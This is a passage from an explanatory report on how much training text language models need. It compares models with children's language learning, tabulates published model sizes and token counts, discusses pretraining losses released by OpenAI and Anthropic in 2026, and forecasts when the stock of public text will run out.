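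Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families varied in quality. Scores tended to be higher when the transcripts had more varied grammatical patterns and more exchanges between child and caregiver. These associations are tentative because the study measured 175 features across only 20 families. Feng and colleagues also found that the models' word probabilities predicted the age at which children learn words no better than a simple count of how often each word occurs.

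### What such models can show about infants

In their September 2026 review, Bazin and colleagues doubt that this research provides much evidence about how infants learn syntax. Researchers don't agree on what a realistic corpus contains. Transcribed speech made up only about 19 percent of GPT-BERT's training text, and the 2025 winner trained on 10 million words used no child-directed speech. Most models also process their corpus several times, while a child hears each sentence once. Many of the best models predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so they poorly represent someone who has to understand and produce speech in order.

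The models also tend to generalize differently from people. In one test, researchers train a model on labelled sentences that fit two rules equally well. One rule is grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other is superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a". Scores range from −1, if the model always follows the superficial rule, to 1, if it always follows the grammatical one. ELC-BERT scored −0.01 with a corpus of 10 million words and 0.10 with one of 100 million. Most other entries in the 2023 competition preferred the superficial rule.

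Bazin and colleagues conclude that infants and language models learn differently. They argue partly that a good model of an infant should benefit from child-directed speech, yet replacing Wikipedia with it makes no consistent difference to the models. The models' preference for superficial rules is better evidence. The argument from child-directed speech assumes that infants depend on it, but Bazin and colleagues acknowledge that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it.

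A model that learned English well from 100 million words would show that trillions are unnecessary, even if it learned in a way quite unlike an infant's.

### Possible explanations of the gap

Evolution may have given children useful expectations about language or about sequences in general. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested one general expectation, that nearby words matter most. They made a small transformer's access to earlier words fade with distance, as human memory does, but left the last three to seven words intact. Accuracy on BLiMP rose by 1.0 point with 10 million words and 2.3 points with 100 million. When the most recent words faded too, the loss got slightly worse. The experiment shows that a built-in preference can substitute for some text, but the benefit was small, and the experiment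 did not test for an inborn grammar.

**Sight and action.** A child hears "cup" while looking at a cup or reaching for one. The BabyLM organizers ran a track in which half the text was captions paired with photographs. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports no improvement over the baselines in 2024, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) says that no entry in this track has ever beaten the baselines. But captioned photographs are a poor substitute for years of watching and handling things, and none of these entries tested the effect of acting on the world.

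Parents respond to what a child says, and in the 2025 interaction track a larger model could similarly correct or score a smaller model's writing. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry did better than the best ones trained without a teacher, even though the teachers had learned from far more text. This counts against simple correction as the main explanation for why children need less text than models, but a teacher model can't respond to a shared situation as a parent does.

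Speech to children is simple and repetitive, which might make it easier to learn from, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61 percent on BLiMP whether the text came from CHILDES or Wikipedia. On Yang and colleagues' harder pairs, child-oriented text did better, with 65 percent against 49 percent at 10 million words. Sorting text from easy to hard was the most popular idea in the 2023 and 2025 competitions, but it rarely helped much. In the Chinese competition, starting with short sequences raised the average understanding score from 59.7 to 61.0.

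**Learning method** is the explanation with the most experimental support. Changes to the network and training task closed most of the gap on BLiMP, and strong regularization and ensembles also reduce the text a model needs to reach a given loss. Choshen and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that BabyLM entries probably use no more computation than a child's brain does. If so, children may also have the advantage of doing much more processing per word, though extra computation has so far only let models match those trained on a few times as much text.

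Researchers have tested all of these explanations to some extent, but mostly one at a time and in simplified form, so the experiments can't rule out that several work together in a child.

### Whether people are the right yardstick

Children are good evidence about learning to speak and understand, but not about reaching a low loss, because people are bad at predicting the next token. In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models in two experiments, one measuring how often the first guess was right and the other measuring perplexity. People did worse than even a small version of GPT-3 in both. The experiments may understate what people know, because guessing tokens is unfamiliar to them and they find it hard to state exact probabilities. Still, nobody has shown that a person can reach the loss of a large model after hearing 100 million words.

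Children show that a learner can master grammar and ordinary meaning without a large corpus. Very low loss may still require one, because much of the loss that remains after a model has learned these depends on names, facts and specialized subjects, and a twelve-year-old knows far fewer facts than a large model.

Reading times are further evidence that a model can predict text well without processing it as people do. People generally take longer to read words that are harder to predict, so researchers test how well a model's word probabilities account for reading times. Among smaller models, those with lower loss usually do better on this test. But Oh and Schuler found in 2023 that the relationship reverses after about 2 billion tokens of training, more than ten times what a child hears. One proposed reason, which Thamma and Heilbron explain, is that large models memorize rare words and names,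 and so predict them much better than human readers do.

Thamma and Heilbron found that too much training text can't be the only reason why models that predict text better can predict reading times worse. They tested models with a fading memory, which is more like human memory. Even when trained on just 10 million words, these models predicted text better than ordinary ones but predicted reading times worse. The errors were concentrated on rare words but did not show the pattern expected from memorization. Models trained on 100 million words predicted reading times better than those trained on 10 million.

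## Models in use and forecasts of text supply

Most controlled experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and far less text than commercial models. Text might run out at the scale of deployed models, and since 2020 their developers have increased the amount of training text much faster than model size.

### Models with published sizes

The table lists models whose developers have published both parameter and token counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters process each token.

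| Model | Year | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 175 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 | 70 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 | 70 | 2 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 | 405 | 15 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 400 |
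| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36 | 60,000 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 | 22 | 36 | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 480 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 | 40 | 28.5 | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 32 | 650 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 107 times as many tokens as GPT-3, with about 9 times as many total parameters but only 28 percent as many active ones. GPT-3 makes this comparison extreme because it trained on very little text for its size. Compared with Chinchilla, DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 23 times as many tokens and has about 23 times as many total parameters, so both models have 20 tokens per total parameter. This match is probably a coincidence, since the best split of a training budget between model size and data depends on the compute per token, and therefore on the active parameters.

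Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro use roughly one in thirty of their parameters for each token. The experiments of January 2025 suggest about 240 training tokens per active parameter for such models, and these two were trained on two to three times that many.

Developers train small models much further past the optimum because these models take little compute to run. Under the additive formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, Qwen3-0.6B's small size adds 0.43 nats to its loss, and its limited text adds only 0.02. The formula is unreliable at such an extreme ratio of text to parameters, but more text of the same kind would probably help this model very little.

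All these counts are of training tokens. Developers rarely publish the number of unique tokens, or say how much of the text came from other models, so the table can't show how much human writing each model needed.

### What closed laboratories leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter or token counts for their leading models. OpenAI stopped publishing them with GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Laboratories also usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

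Outside evaluators who see confidential figures often can't publish them. METR, an organization that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

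In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining losses of several years of models. These figures are the best public evidence about progress in closed models, but neither company disclosed the parameter and token counts that would help explain them.

### OpenAI's loss measurements

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of one unreleased model, on held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, and the unreleased model 0.732. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure as nats per token. If that is right, perplexity fell from 2.47 for GPT-4o to 2.14 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The values are this low partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

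Nearly all of the improvement came in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

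The steep part of the curve may exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz worries that the figures might not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o, though that switch came well before the steep fall. The held-out code sample was also small, as OpenAI acknowledged. Some critics suspect that newer models do better on this test because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov checked this in 19 open-weight models, using web text, code and a mixture of other material published after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, which makes the choice of code less worrying, but OpenAI's models could still differ.

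The fall may also be real but not a lasting change of pace. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied the accumulated research and unused compute all at once. The commenter cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If this is right, part of the steep fall was catching up, and the earlier flat stretch is weak evidence about the limits of pretraining.

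### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart) lists many of the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, reached 0.237, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.225. These values cannot be compared with OpenAI's, which come from OpenAI's private code.

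In the listed values, Anthropic's loss fell at a rate of about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026, but the rate only roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. The comparison is rough because it depends on where one divides the period, but it fits the idea that OpenAI was partly catching up.

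Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. That total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong discussion. One reply there notes that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

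The amount of training text can vary widely under this limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 operations would train an ordinary model with about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters, the same compute would train a model with 160 billion active parameters on 104 trillion tokens. Both figures are upper limits for pretraining, since reinforcement learning uses part of the compute.

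Kaplan attributes the modest compute to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. But he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and 机器之心 explains that laboratories also need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A model's own training run can be fairly small because its developer has already used a lot of compute to find a good method and prepare good text.

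### Similar loss, different ability

In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score. This can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

The table compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. 机器之心 reported all the values. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company. The index scores are more comparable across companies, although Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public ones.

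| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

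GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse.

Improvements in ability and loss have also sped up at different times. The best score on the public version of the index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for most of that period. METR's analysis of the OpenAI data found that when the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the index did not speed up to the same extent.

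Lower loss still seems to help. For the 19 open-weight models, Ivanov could predict index scores quite accurately from the loss before reinforcement learning and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. The ratio between these rates may differ for closed models.

Jozefowicz and colleagues argued in 2016 that a very good language model needs a large amount of text. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 qualifies this, because it means a developer can make a model more capable without more pretraining text. It does not show that reinforcement learning could replace a large corpus, because both models had already learned from one. Raschka describes the stages as complementary, with pretraining supplying knowledge and later training teaching the model to use it.

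### Why the curves cannot separate size, text and method

Different changes can lower loss by the same amount, so the drop in loss alone does not show which change a developer made. By the refitted additive formula, tripling the size of Llama 3.1 405B would lower its loss by 0.014 nats. Training it on five times as much text would have the same effect, and so would a better method that made each token as useful as five. The formula comes from much smaller models, so the exact numbers are only illustrative.

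In OpenAI's data, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. Mowshowitz attributes GPT-4.5's loss to its larger size, but OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-5.5 reached a similar value. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of release date, which would help separate the effects of compute and method. Researchers would still need N and D to separate the effects of model size and the amount of training text.

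Developers can also change the measured loss without changing the finished model much. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 summarizes them, include lowering the learning rate differently at the end of training and switching to a text-diffusion objective. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be very capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI or Anthropic did anything like this, but changes in ordinary training practice could have smaller effects of the same kind.

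### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers who know the size and training text of many models can estimate the contribution of better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) does this with over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It extends the additive formula by letting the effective number of parameters and tokens grow with the year of publication. If a newer model has a lower loss than an older one with the same N and D, the researchers attribute the difference to better methods.

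They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, which is a factor of 64 to 1.5 a year, so the rate is very uncertain. They also concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than better methods over those years. Kaplan's claim that algorithms have dominated concerns a later period and closed models, so both conclusions can be true.

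*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) measured ability instead of loss, placing models and benchmarks on one scale by comparing how different models did on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains how to combine the trend in ability with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement compute can account for. By this method, the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year, or by half every 4.6 months. This rate should be higher than an estimate based on pretraining loss alone, because it also includes improvements in reinforcement learning.

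Neither estimate separates better algorithms from better text, which also lowers the compute needed for a given result. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) attributed more of the gain at small scale to text than to models. Some of the apparent progress in methods may therefore come from choosing and preparing corpora better.

The rates may also depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves 10 percent of the compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory that moved from the smaller scale to the larger would benefit far more from the same design, without anyone having improved it. So a sixfold gain per year at the frontier does not mean that small models improved sixfold,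 and some of the gain would have been unavailable without the growth in compute.

### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known forecast of when text will run out, in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised in 2024). They first predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text, such as books and edited articles, before 2026. In the revised version they gave a later date, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved as good for training models as such curated sources.

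In their 2024 estimate of text on the public web, Villalobos and colleagues put Google's index at about 250 billion pages containing about 510 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per page. They then adjusted the total down because developers discard most web text as too poor or repetitive, and up because developers can train on the rest several times. If developers keep a fifth of the text and repetition triples its value, for instance, the effective stock is 510 × 0.2 × 3, or 306 trillion tokens. The published estimate is about 300 trillion, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

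The date when training sets would match the stock of text depends on how fast they grow. Historically, they grew about 2.4-fold a year. Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about one-twentieth of the stock. At the historical rate, a 20-fold increase takes 3.4 years, which gives late 2027. With a stock of 100 trillion tokens the date would be mid-2026, and with 1,000 trillion it would be early 2029. The published forecast has a median of 2028 and a range of 2026 to 2032, since it also allows for uncertainty about future growth.

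The trend held almost exactly for a year. Qwen3, released in April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3. At that rate, training sets would have reached about 155 trillion tokens by December 2026. But the two 2026 models in the table used 28.5 and 32 trillion. Among models with published token counts, growth has therefore stalled well below the estimated stock of text, though closed laboratories may have used more.

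The pause doesn't show that text has run out, because developers may have found that higher-quality text or reinforcement learning was a better use of their compute. They have also looked beyond ordinary web pages. For Qwen3, Alibaba used one model to extract text from PDF documents and others to write textbooks and exercises. The extracted text adds human writing that web crawlers often miss, while the model-written text adds tokens but doesn't increase the stock of human-written text.

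How close the limit is depends largely on how strictly developers filter text. The heavily cleaned corpus that Mohri and colleagues describe has 3.8 trillion tokens. Training on it for four epochs is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much new text, or about 14 trillion tokens, so a developer who used only this text would already have run short in 2024. But Mohri and colleagues also found that large models can learn from text that strict filters reject, which would make more of the web usable as compute grows.

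When the stock of text runs out depends just as much on the ratio of training tokens to model parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on 300 trillion tokens would require a model with 15 trillion parameters and about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, 270 times the limit that most 2026 Claude models stayed under. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 650 tokens per active parameter, the same text would require only 8.3 × 10^26 operations. Training small models on a lot of text makes them cheaper to run, but it uses up the stock at a much lower level of compute. Better algorithms would make the stock last longer if they let a model reach the same ability with fewer tokens.

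### Languages with less text

Text is already scarce for most languages. English accounts for over 40 percent of the pages in recent editions of Common Crawl and Chinese for about 5 percent, although a far larger share of the world's people speak Chinese. Chinese text is scarce partly because people write much of it inside apps such as WeChat, where web crawlers can't read it.

If Chinese also made up 5 percent of the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, there would be about 25 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering, and 5 trillion if developers kept a fifth. Those 5 trillion tokens are less than a sixth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on. A developer could still train a good Chinese model on them, but would need other languages or private sources to match the amount of human text that the largest current models use.

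By the same calculation, a language with 0.01 percent of the web has only about 10 billion usable tokens, enough at 20 tokens per parameter for a model with 500 million parameters. Training for four epochs would be equivalent to having 37 billion tokens, enough for a model with 1.9 billion parameters. Many languages have far less text. These calculations are crude, since languages differ in how many tokens they need for the same content and in how much of their web text is worth keeping.

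Developers usually get around the shortage of text in smaller languages by training one model on many languages, as Alibaba did with 119 for Qwen3. The model can then learn most facts and general skills from the languages with more text, and it needs text in the smaller language mainly for vocabulary, grammar and local knowledge. This is plausible because common grammar takes far less text to learn than world knowledge, but the model still needs a very large corpus in other languages.

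### Whether scaling is near its limits

The 2026 AI100 report, part of a century-long study of AI based at Stanford University, presents scaling as near its limits. Loss measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic count against the strongest version of that view, that pretraining has stopped improving. Both companies' newest unreleased models have a lower loss than any model they have released, and Raschka takes OpenAI's loss curve as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued.

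The same measurements are consistent with a narrower version of the claim, that adding more human text will soon stop being practical. Published token counts have levelled off at around 30 trillion while loss has kept falling, as one would expect if developers now rely more on better methods and better text. But the models with published token counts are not the ones with published losses. If OpenAI and Anthropic trained their 2026 models on 100 trillion tokens, the falling loss would be evidence that more text still works. If they used 20 trillion, it would be evidence that they no longer need to add more.
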